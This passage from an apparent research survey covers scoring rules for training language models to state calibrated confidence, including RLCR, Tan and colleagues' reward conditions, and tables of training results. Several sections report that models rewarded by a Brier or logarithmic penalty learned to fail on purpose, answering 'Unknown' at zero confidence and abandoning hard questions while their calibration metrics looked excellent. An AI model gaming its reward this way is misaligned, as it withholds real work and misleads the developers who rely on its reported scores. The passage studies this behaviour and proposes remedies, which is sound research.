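A negative β therefore produces hedging, and a positive one produces overconfidence. Suppose instead that the model trains on only the worst half of the rewards. If 75% of its answers are right and its stated confidence is above one half, the worst half consists of all the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones, so the model learns as if it were right only half the time.

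Strongly risk-seeking training can cause a different problem with forecasts of a single event. If the event has probability p and β is greater than 1/[2p(1 − p)], scattering reports around p beats honestly reporting p every time. This threshold is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 2.7 when p is 0.75. Scattering helps because some reports will score well whatever happens, and the objective gives extra weight to the best scores. In a simple demonstration by Jiang and colleagues, training found the best option only when β was at least 4.

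The method of Dong and colleagues normalizes rewards before applying the exponential, so it has the same bias that normalization causes. For an event with a probability of 0.75, the method would favour reports about a quarter of a standard deviation above the group's average, even if that average were already too high. It also penalizes reports far from the average, so the reports might converge before reaching the limit. If each output had its own answer, the method would push confidence to 0.5. Normalization magnifies even a small gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, so risk aversion would not fade as the gap narrowed.

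### How this differs from human hedging

People in Ouagadougou hedged towards 50%, whereas normalization usually pushes reports away from 50%, and further than a taste for risk would. For an event with a probability of 0.51, the risk-loving reporter with u(x) = x² would report 0.53, while normalization eventually pushes the report as far as it can go.

Larger payments increased the hedging in Ouagadougou, but under GRPO, multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. A bonus given to every output in the group disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average. An economist who varied the stakes to test for a risk attitude would therefore find no effect, even if normalization had led the model to report 99% for events with a 60% chance. The economist could find the error by comparing the reports with how often the events happen.

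## Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A language model that reports its confidence in its own answer controls the event it is predicting, which the theory of belief elicitation usually rules out. By choosing what to answer, the model can set its chance of being correct anywhere from zero to the best it can manage.

A proper scoring rule makes an honest report the best one for a given event, but some events allow better expected scores than others. This makes confidence reward hacking possible. A model rewarded only by the Brier score can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0. If it instead attempts a hard question and honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected penalty is p(1 − p).

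### How large the bonus must be

The obvious remedy is a bonus for correct answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the reward then subtracts the Brier penalty multiplied by a weight k. An honest model that is right with probability p expects

p − kp(1 − p),

while a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 earns exactly 0. If the model has a 30% chance of being right and the weight is 2, honesty earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, so the model does better by failing on purpose. With a weight of 1, honesty earns 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 and the model does better by trying.

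The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under four rules. Deliberate failure earns 0 under all of them.

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty, no bonus | Bonus of 1, Brier weight 2 | Bonus of 1, Brier weight 1 | Bonus of 1, logarithmic weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
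| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With a Brier weight of 2, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. With the logarithmic rule, the threshold is about 65%. With a Brier weight of 1, the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of success, so an attempt is worthwhile whenever success is possible.

Damani and colleagues use this last reward in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They prove that, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is correct. They also prove that, among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward.

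Their theorem also covers other proper rules and other sizes of bonus. The convex function g that generates a proper rule gives a short way to derive it. An honest reporter with belief p expects g(p) from the scoring rule, so with a bonus of λ for a correct answer, the model expects λp + g(p). The slope of this expression is λ + g′(p), which is smallest at p = 0 because g is convex. A better chance of success therefore never lowers the expected reward if, and only if,

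λ ≥ −g′(0).

For the Brier score, g′(0) = −1, so the bonus must be at least as large as the weight on the penalty. For the logarithmic rule, g′(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], which falls without bound as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is large enough.

The same convexity explains why a bad rule can cause total failure. If the slope is negative at zero, the expected reward first falls and then rises as p increases, so the model maximizes it either by trying as hard as it can or by making sure that it fails.

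Damani and colleagues summarise their condition as requiring a bounded scoring rule, but only the penalty for stating low confidence in a right answer needs a bound. The logarithmic rule causes trouble because that penalty grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. Its penalty for a wrong answer also grows without limit as confidence approaches 1, but this does no harm here because it creates no incentive to give a wrong answer.

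### Rewards that cannot be hacked

Tan and colleagues give a more general test, which allows the bonus to vary with the stated confidence c. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer and w(c) the reward for a wrong one. They prove that honest confidence and best effort are optimal exactly when three conditions hold:

- f′(c)/(1 − c) = −w′(c)/c at every confidence between 0 and 1.
- As c rises, f never falls and w never rises.
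- As c approaches 0, f is at least as large as w.

The first two conditions are the familiar requirements for a proper rule. The third prevents deliberate failure by ensuring that even a model that claims to have no chance of being right does not lose reward by being right. If f is also strictly increasing and w strictly decreasing, the model's only optimal choice is to try its best and report its confidence honestly. The usual reward of 1 or 0 meets all three conditions but not this stricter standard, because it gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly, though it gives no reason to fail either.

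Tan and colleagues show that every reward that passes the test can be built from a series of imaginary exams, apart from constants added for correct and wrong answers. An exam with threshold t gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Kalai and colleagues proposed this kind of grading to discourage guessing. Suppose a model that states confidence c takes exams with every threshold from 0 to 1, answering those with thresholds below c and leaving the rest blank. The weighted total of its points is a reward that cannot be hacked, whatever non-negative weights the designer gives the exams.

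The construction shows why a model doesn't benefit from answering wrong on purpose. A wrong answer at confidence 0 is equivalent to leaving every exam blank, which scores nothing, while an honest model answers only the exams on which it expects to gain. Weights of 2(1 − t) produce the RLCR reward. Equal weights produce a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This reward doesn't encourage deliberate failure either, even though its penalty for a confident error has no limit.

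RLCR also offers the same incentives as matching probabilities, the laboratory method in which people name a lottery they find as attractive as a bet on the event. A person who reports c wins with probability (1 − c²)/2 + c if the event happens and (1 − c²)/2 if it does not. Doubling these chances and subtracting 1 gives 2c − c² and −c², which are the RLCR rewards for correct and wrong answers. This explains why matching probabilities gave people no reason to fail in Pęski and Stewart's quiz, while the binarized rule, which pays according to the Brier score alone, gave them one.

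### What RLCR achieved in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two passages. To make some questions uncertain, they removed one of the two relevant passages from a third of the questions and both from another third. In a separate run, they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. They used GRPO without standard-deviation normalization, so the bias from that step did not affect the results.

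| Training data and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

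Calibration improved greatly, including on subjects absent from the training data, but errors of 0.21 and 0.25 are still large. The RLCR model's confidences also tended to add up to more than 100% when it gave several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, though the written analysis also helped. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of only 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

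A fairer comparison is with a second model of the same size, trained to judge whether the first model's answers are correct. On HotpotQA, this classifier had a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, slightly worse than RLCR. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78. RLCR's clearer advantage is that it needs only one model.

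The results held for other starting models, though less strongly for one. RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. In both cases, accuracy was within a percentage point of the accuracy from correctness-only training.

Damani and colleagues report "no loss in accuracy" in their conference abstract, but their table shows small losses in three of four comparisons and a gain in the fourth. *RL-ARC*, which repeated the mathematics training with harder tests included, found larger losses for some models. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 54.8% under RLCR and 56.9% under correctness-only training. The corresponding figures were 66.0% and 66.6% for Qwen3-8B, and 52.1% and 59.5% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. On other subjects, though, both Qwen3-8B and the Llama model were more accurate under RLCR than under correctness-only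 training.

The theorem doesn't rule out such losses, because it describes the best possible policy, not how quickly training finds it. Under RLCR, the expected reward for an honest model with chance p of being right is p², so raising that chance on a hard question from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. Under the usual reward, the same improvement adds 0.1. RLCR uses the smallest bonus that the theorem permits, which leaves almost no incentive to improve on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. A larger bonus would strengthen that incentive without changing which stated confidence maximizes expected reward.

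### When models learned to fail

Damani and colleagues removed the bonus by taking a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions and training it further with the Brier score alone. As predicted, its accuracy fell to almost zero, because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When they trained only the analysis and confidence, not the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

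They also tested a logarithmic rule with a bonus of 1 on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt said that it could answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. After training with the logarithmic rule, the model gave that response almost every time and had an accuracy of zero. After training with the Brier score and the same bonus, it made real predictions, was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

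On HotpotQA, accuracy did not collapse under the logarithmic rule. It was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% under RLCR, and Damani and colleagues saw no evidence of hacking. However, all the test questions came with both relevant passages, while two thirds of the training questions lacked at least one. The model could have given up on some of the harder questions, and this test would not have shown it.

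Tan and colleagues separated questions by difficulty to look for this kind of selective failure. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on two mathematics datasets, BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K, and on HotpotQA with and without passages removed. They also trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B on some of these datasets. All training covered the whole output, without standard-deviation normalization. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy. The last three columns group questions from the version of HotpotQA with passages removed by how many of the two relevant passages remained.

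| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Both passages | One passage | Neither passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty, no bonus | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bonus of 1, Brier weight 1 (RLCR) | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Bonus of 1, Brier weight 2 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
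| Bonus of 1, logarithmic weight 1 | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The logarithmic rule without a bonus also reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset. With a bonus of 1, either a Brier weight of 2 or a logarithmic weight of 1 led to complete failure on DeepMath. On HotpotQA with passages removed, both settings hurt accuracy most on the hardest questions. The Brier weight of 2 reduced accuracy by about a sixth when both passages were present and by more than half when neither was. The logarithmic rule did more damage, as expected from its higher break-even point. Some models that had stopped giving real answers responded "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

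Yet a Brier weight of 2 caused no visible hacking on BigMath, and neither rule did much harm on the original HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues leave the reasons for later work, but most of the results are consistent with whether accuracy was above or below the break-even points. On BigMath and the original HotpotQA, correctness-only training brought accuracy to about 66%, just above both break-even points, so giving up on every question would have lowered the model's reward. On DeepMath, accuracy reached only 42%, so giving up raised the reward. Accuracy was also 42% on HotpotQA with passages removed, but there the model could detect which questions lacked the necessary facts, and it gave up mainly on those.

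The results for Qwen3-4B fit this account. Under the logarithmic rule with a bonus, the model did not give up on DeepMath and reached 78.7% accuracy. On HotpotQA with passages removed, the same rule reduced its accuracy from 21.3% to 10.5% when neither passage was present, but only from 66.6% to 62.8% when both were.

An incentive to fail isn't always enough to make a model fail on purpose. On the hardest third of BigMath, with a Brier weight of 2, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 32% of questions correctly, so it would have earned more by failing on all of them. But its average stated confidence on them was 46%, so it had not fully learned which questions were hard. A model better at judging its own chances might have been more prone to hacking.

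A developer who checked only the confidence scores would have picked the wrong model. On HotpotQA with passages removed, Qwen2.5-3B had a calibration error of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97 under the logarithmic rule, compared with 0.06 and 0.75 under RLCR. But under the logarithmic rule it answered only 9.5% of the questions correctly, and its confidence scores were good because deliberate failures are easy to predict. Overall accuracy can also hide the problem if gains on easy questions outweigh losses on hard ones.

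The logarithmic rule can be made safe by reducing its weight and limiting the confidences a model can state. Tan and colleagues had models state a whole number from 0 to 100, which they converted to a probability between about 0.5% and 99.5%. With a weight of 0.19 and a bonus of 1, a correct answer at the lowest confidence receives slightly more reward than a wrong one. Qwen2.5-3B scored 43.3% on DeepMath with this rule, slightly higher than when trained on correctness alone.

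The reward built from equally weighted exams gives no incentive to fail, but it can still reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B reached only 26.4% on DeepMath when trained with it. One likely reason is that it rewards progress on hard questions even less than RLCR does. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.016 to the expected reward.

Developers may want a model to decline when it has little chance of being right. To encourage this, Tan and colleagues propose subtracting constants, chosen to match a threshold, from the rewards for correct and wrong answers. But if a designer applies their formula to RLCR with a threshold of 0.25, a model that answers and honestly reports its chance p of being right earns (p − 0.25)² on average, while declining with a reported confidence of 0 earns 0.0625. The model would then do better by declining whenever p was below 0.5, twice the intended threshold.

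### A stake in being right

In laboratory experiments, a bonus that depends on the event being predicted biases the reports of risk-averse people. Such a bonus does not change which confidence report is best for a learner that maximises average reward. When the learner also chooses the answer, however, the bonus favours answers that are more likely to be right.

Under the quadratic rule, a bonus of 1 is the smallest that leads risk-averse people to understate every probability between 0 and 1. It is also the smallest that removes the motive for deliberate failure in a risk-neutral learner that chooses its own answers.

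This remedy therefore depends on training that is risk neutral. Suppose a developer combines the RLCR reward with the risk-averse exponential objective at β = −2, and each sampled output has its own answer. The best confidence then satisfies

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × e^(−4r).

A model that is right 75% of the time does best under this objective by stating a confidence of only 39%. Without the bonus, it does best by stating 64%, so the bonus that stops the model from failing on purpose would also make its stated confidence much less accurate.

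## How the choice of scoring rule affects trained models

A model that always found the report with the highest expected score would learn the same confidences under every strictly proper rule. Real training doesn't produce such a model, and the rules differ in how much reward a model loses when its stated confidence is wrong.

### Penalties near 0 and 1

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of c. The error lowers its expected reward by (p − c)² under the Brier score and by

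p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − c)]

under the logarithmic rule.

| True chance | Stated confidence | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 0.0081 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.0081 | 0.031 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.0001 | 0.014 |

Under the Brier score, a nine-point error in a reported probability adds the same expected penalty whatever the true probability is. Under the logarithmic rule, if the true probability is 90%, reporting 99% adds almost five times as much expected penalty as reporting 81%. An answer with a 99% chance of being right is ten times as likely to be wrong as one with a 99.9% chance, which matters to anyone who relies on very confident answers, yet the Brier score gives a model almost no incentive to distinguish them.

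### A scoring rule as a set of bets

The exams that Kalai and colleagues proposed show where these differences come from. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2 on average.

Multiplying these points by 1 − t turns the exam into a bet that pays 1 − t if the answer is right and costs t if it is wrong. The average gain is p − t. A model that states a confidence of c in effect accepts every bet with t below c and declines the rest. If it states 90% when its true chance is 70%, it accepts all the bets with t between 0.7 and 0.9, and each of them loses on average. Its total expected loss is

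∫ (t − p) g″(t) dt, from t = p to t = c,

where g is the convex function that generates the rule. The second derivative g″(t) is therefore the weight that the rule places on the bet at t. For the Brier score the weight is 2 at every t. For the logarithmic rule it is 1/[t(1 − t)], which is 4 at 50%, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%.

Tan and colleagues credit two other groups, led by Jiayun Wu and Sean Wu, with turning these exams into training rewards. The aim is what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, in which a model answers if its confidence is above the threshold it is given and otherwise abstains.

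Developers can also choose the weights to suit how the model will be used. If a hospital sends every answer below 90% confidence to a doctor, saying 95% instead of 85% matters much more than saying 60% instead of 40%, because it changes whether a doctor sees the answer. A rule with extra weight around t = 0.9 would penalise that error more, and it would still be strictly proper as long as every other bet kept some weight.

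### Capping the logarithmic penalty

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained models with the logarithmic rule and treated any confidence below 0.1% as 0.1% and any above 99.9% as 99.9%. This limits the penalty for a wrong answer to 6.9. (Their printed formula leaves the penalty at full confidence uncapped, but their text describes a limit at both ends.)

The rule stops being strictly proper only beyond these limits. A model with a 99.99% chance of being right gets the same score whether it states 99.9%, 99.99% or 100%, so the rule neither favors nor penalizes the honest answer among these three.

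Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that the effect is negligible when the limit is close enough to 0 and 1. But their models stated confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and on such a coarse scale the limit determines how sure a model should be before it says 10. The rule treats a 9 as 90% and a 10 as 99.9%. Setting the expected rewards of the two answers equal shows that 10 is the better choice only when the chance of being right is above 97.8%. That threshold would be 96.0% if the limit were 99%, and 95% under the Brier score. With no limit, a model should say 10 only if it is certain.

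### Rules that penalise one kind of error more

Tan and colleagues ordered a series of rewards from most lenient towards overconfidence to most lenient towards underconfidence. They define a rule as having an overconfidence bias if overstating the true chance by any amount δ is always penalized less than understating it by δ. An underconfidence bias is the reverse. The Brier score has neither bias, because the penalty is δ² in both cases.

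A model that overstates a chance of p accepts bets with t just above p, and one that understates it declines bets with t just below p. If a rule's weights fall as t rises, it penalizes overstatement less than an equal understatement, so it has an overconfidence bias. In the family that Tan and colleagues call Overconfidence-k, the weight on each bet is proportional to 1/(t + 1/k). In Underconfidence-k, it is proportional to 1/(1 − t + 1/k). Both become the RLCR reward as k approaches zero. As k grows, Underconfidence-k approaches the reward built from equally weighted exams, and Overconfidence-k approaches the usual reward for correctness alone.

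The table shows the expected loss for a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right, calculated from their formulas.

| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Equally weighted exams | 0.130 | 0.047 |

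A model that thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 60% or 80% does best by stating 70% under every strictly proper rule, because the expected reward for any given report is linear in the chance of success. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of its chance will lean towards the error with the smaller penalty, but this is wrong for a model that can choose its report exactly.

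The asymmetry does matter when reports are imprecise, as they are when a model samples its words partly at random. Suppose half of a model's reports land 20 points above the number it aims for and half land 20 points below. If its true chance is 70%, the model scores best by aiming for 70% under the Brier score, 60% under the reward from equally weighted exams, and 75% under Overconfidence-1000.

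### What happened in training

The next table shows average stated confidence minus accuracy after training, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model was underconfident. The first four columns are for Qwen2.5-3B and the last two for Qwen3-4B. "Reduced" is the version of HotpotQA with passages removed.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Reduced | Reduced, Qwen3 | DeepMath, Qwen3 |
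|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 57 | 33 | 55 | 38 | 45 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 8 | 33 | 23 | 33 | 10 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 2 | −3 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 27 |
| RLCR | 2 | −1 | 12 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 35 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | −4 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| Equally weighted exams | 1 | −3 | 11 | 5 | 18 | 6 |

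Overconfidence falls sharply over the first few rows in most columns but changes little after Overconfidence-4. For Qwen3-4B on the reduced HotpotQA, it rises slightly towards the bottom. Tan and colleagues report a similar overall trend for Gemma 4 E2B.

The exception is Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the numbers follow no clear order. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the many outputs that did not follow the required format, which lowered accuracy. The accuracy figures fit that explanation. The model scored only 45% under both the correctness-only reward and Underconfidence-1, compared with 70% under RLCR.

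The trend is weaker evidence about asymmetry than it looks, because the rewards also differ in strength. Tan and colleagues scaled them so that a right answer at full confidence always earns 1 and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. With this scaling, when a model states 90% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, Overconfidence-1000 penalises it only a tenth as much as RLCR does. Qwen2.5-3B started training with stated confidences 46 to 76 percentage points above its accuracy, so a weak penalty could have left it overconfident even if the penalty had been symmetric. Tan and colleagues prove that multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not make it hackable, so researchers could separate the effects of asymmetry and strength by training with a stronger version of Overconfidence-1000.

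Results with a reduced logarithmic rule are a further hint that strength matters. When scaled by 0.19 to prevent confidence reward hacking, the rule puts less weight than RLCR on each bet with t between about 11% and 89%. Qwen2.5-3B trained with this rule was overconfident by 5 points on BigMath, 15 on HotpotQA and 10 on the reduced version of HotpotQA, compared with 2, 12 and 6 under RLCR. On DeepMath, it was underconfident by 5 points.

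On HotpotQA, none of the rewards brought overconfidence below 11 points. The training questions were a mix of easy, medium and hard, while the test questions were all hard, so some of this overconfidence probably comes from the change in difficulty.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. The RLCR model was overconfident by only 2 points on BigMath overall, but it was underconfident by 9 points on the easiest third of questions and overconfident by 19 on the hardest third. The reward from equally weighted exams produced nearly the same pattern. Tan and colleagues sorted the questions by how often another model, Llama 3.1, solved them. A model that cannot distinguish hard questions from easy ones will show this pattern even if it is perfectly calibrated overall, so the pattern does not necessarily mean that the models were poorly calibrated.

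### A logarithmic reward and a Brier loss

Two other experiments show how well each of the main rules can work, though neither compares the rules. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used PPO with the capped logarithmic reward to train models, mostly an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, on trivia questions. They scaled the reward from −1 to 1 and gave −3 for outputs in the wrong format. Accuracy stayed at 63% because they trained only the confidence.

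Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used the Brier score without reinforcement learning. Their model writes an answer, and a program checks whether it is right. The program then reads off the probability qᵢ that the model assigns to each possible confidence i from 0 to 100, and adjusts the model to reduce

Σᵢ qᵢ(y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the average Brier penalty that the model would receive if it stated its confidence many times, so there is no noise from sampling the confidence. The loss equals the squared error of the average confidence plus the variance of the confidences, so it also discourages the model from spreading its probability over many numbers. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

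| Training | Model | Test questions | Calibration error, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic reward | Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.35, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.86 |
| Logarithmic reward | Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.28, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.88 |
| Logarithmic reward | Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.36, 0.13 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Logarithmic reward | Llama-3-8B | MedQA (medicine) | 0.45, 0.11 | 0.51, 0.66 |
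| Logarithmic reward | Llama-3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.28, 0.29 | 0.54, 0.64 |
| Brier loss | Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.48, 0.04 | 0.69, 0.74 |
| Brier loss | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.63, 0.42 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Brier loss | Ministral-8B | HotpotQA | 0.68, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.79 |
| Brier loss | Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.19, 0.04 | 0.60, 0.68 |

Models trained on TriviaQA with the logarithmic reward and on HotpotQA with the Brier loss, so the other rows test kinds of questions they had not trained on. Both methods can bring calibration error close to zero, but the results vary more between models than between rules. Qwen2.5-7B still had an error of 0.42 under the Brier loss. Under the logarithmic reward, it separated right answers from wrong ones very well but had an error of 0.13. The coarse scale from 0 to 10 explains at most about 0.08 of that error, because 9 is still the best report when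 the chance of being right is as high as 97.8%.

Llama-3.1-8B was tested on TriviaQA in both experiments, and its AUROC was much higher with the logarithmic reward than with the Brier loss. But only the model with the logarithmic reward had been trained on TriviaQA, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the scoring rule.

The model trained with the logarithmic reward is more usefully compared with a small classifier that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained to predict from Llama-3-8B's internal activations whether its answers were correct. On TriviaQA, both had a calibration error of 0.02, but the classifier had a lower AUROC, 0.82. On MedQA, the classifier's calibration error was 0.21 and its AUROC was 0.55, so the reward-trained model's confidence carried over better to new subjects.

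The advantage of the Brier loss is that training with it takes little data and computing time. Li and colleagues needed one answer to each of 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics processors. Each of Bani-Harouni and colleagues' runs took seven days on one processor of the same type. Li and colleagues' trained Llama model could also rate answers written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Averaged over five datasets, its ratings had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own ratings.

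### Small errors cost little

Under all smooth proper scoring rules, the expected loss grows with the square of the error near the best report, so small errors lose almost nothing. Economists call this the flat-payoff problem. A person who reports 70% when they believe 75% has an expected loss of only 0.0025 under the Brier score, which may be too little to motivate them to think harder.

A model in training has no such reluctance, but it has to find the better report from noisy rewards. Suppose a class of answers is right 75% of the time. A report of 75% earns 0.0275 more than a report of 70% when the answer is right and 0.0725 less when it is wrong. The average advantage of 0.0025 reaches twice its standard error after about 1,200 answers. If the alternative is a report of 65% instead of 70%, this takes about 300 answers.

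Switching to the logarithmic rule does not help, because it increases the noise by nearly the same factor as the average advantage. The number of answers needed is about 1,250. Multiplying the reward by a constant also increases both by the same factor. Bani-Harouni and colleagues multiplied theirs by five in one experiment to increase its spread, which can matter when the reward is combined with other terms, such as a penalty for bad formatting.

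Qwen2.5-3B wrote about 256,000 answers during each of Tan and colleagues' training runs. That is plenty to correct an error that affects all answers alike, such as general overconfidence. An error of a few points on one narrow kind of question is much harder to detect, which may be one reason calibration often carries over poorly to new subjects.

### Rewarding the search for information

Flat payoffs also weaken the incentive to gather evidence. Under the Brier score, the expected gain from a piece of evidence equals the variance of the resulting belief. If a search were equally likely to move a forecaster from 50% to 40% or to 60%, it would raise their expected score by only 0.01. If a developer subtracted 0.02 from a model's score for each search to save computing time, the model would score higher on average by skipping this one.

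*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies how to design scoring rules that make effort worthwhile. Its example is a teacher who can't see whether a student has studied and can only set a test. In the simplest case, the test has two equally likely answers. Studying reveals the right one with probability q, and takes effort that the student counts as a loss of c points. The rule that makes studying worthwhile with the fewest points gives zero for a wrong answer, c/q for "I don't know" and 2c/q for a right answer.

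If the top payment is 1, an honest "I don't know" earns 0.5 and a known answer earns 1, so studying adds q/2 to the expected score, where q is the chance that the student learns the answer. Under the quadratic rule with the same range of payments, a report of 50% earns 0.75 and a known answer earns 1, so studying adds only q/4. A student who has an 80% chance of learning the answer, and who will study only if the expected gain is more than 0.3, would study under the first rule, where the gain is 0.4, but not under the second, where it is 0.2.

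In terms of bets, the first rule puts all its weight on the bet at t = 0.5, where an uninformed student starts. The search that moves a forecaster from 50% to 40% or 60% is worth 0.1 under this rule, ten times as much as under the Brier score. However, the rule doesn't reward further precision, because the forecaster earns the same for reporting 60% as for reporting 95%. It is also the rule with two pairs of payments that Liu and Saona found to be proper for every degree of risk aversion.

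The designer also has to know what the reporter believes before gathering evidence. If a forecaster already thinks an event is 90% likely, a bet at 50% rewards only evidence strong enough to bring that belief below 50%. Hartline and colleagues cite a result by Chen and Yu showing that, when the designer doesn't know the reporter's initial belief, the quadratic rule gives the best worst-case incentive over a large family of situations. But they also report that the quadratic rule failed to motivate enough effort when students graded each other's work.

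Hartline and colleagues prove that when there are several tasks and a fixed maximum grade, one of two simple rules always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result. The first rule adds up the scores for the separate tasks and caps the total. The second gives full marks if the reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise.

A model that rates its own answers also earns a bonus for correctness, which already rewards finding out more. A model that forecasts outside events is rewarded only through the scoring rule, so the flat payoff matters most for that model. A developer could increase the reward for searching by adding to the Brier score a bet with odds set at the usual starting forecast. Because any weighted sum of proper rules is proper, the honest report would still be uniquely best.

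## Several reports scored together

Economists and AI developers often score several reports at once. Forecasters may pool their payments or compete for a single prize. In training, an output's reward may depend on how it compares with the others in its group, and one output may contain several probabilities. Whether honest reporting remains the best strategy depends on how the scores are combined.

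### Forecasters who pool their payments

Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a 40% chance, another believes 80%, and each receives a Brier penalty. If they report honestly, their penalties total 0.40 if the event happens and 0.80 if it does not. If both report 60%, the totals are 0.32 and 0.72. Their total penalty falls by 0.08 either way, and they can split the reduction so that both gain, but anyone who reads their forecasts will think they agree.

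The saving is the sum of the squared distances between the beliefs and their average, so any group whose members disagree can obtain it. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) report in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* that Chun and Shachter called this arbitrage in 2011 and showed that every strictly proper rule allows it. Each rule is generated by a function g, and the payments for a report r differ between the two outcomes by g′(r). If everyone in the group reports the r at which g′(r) equals the average of g′ over their beliefs, the total payment rises by the same amount in both outcomes. Under the logarithmic rule, g′ is the logarithm of the odds, so the two forecasters would both report 62% and raise their total payment by 0.18.

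The payer usually can't recover the original beliefs from a shared report. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give the example of three forecasters with beliefs of 40%, 50% and 90%, who profit from any shared report between 54.6% and 63.7%. The payer also can't tell which forecaster is most accurate. Chun (2011), in *Strictly proper mechanisms with cooperating players*, points out that a website could collect people's forecasts, report a single combined figure for all of them, and keep the extra payment.

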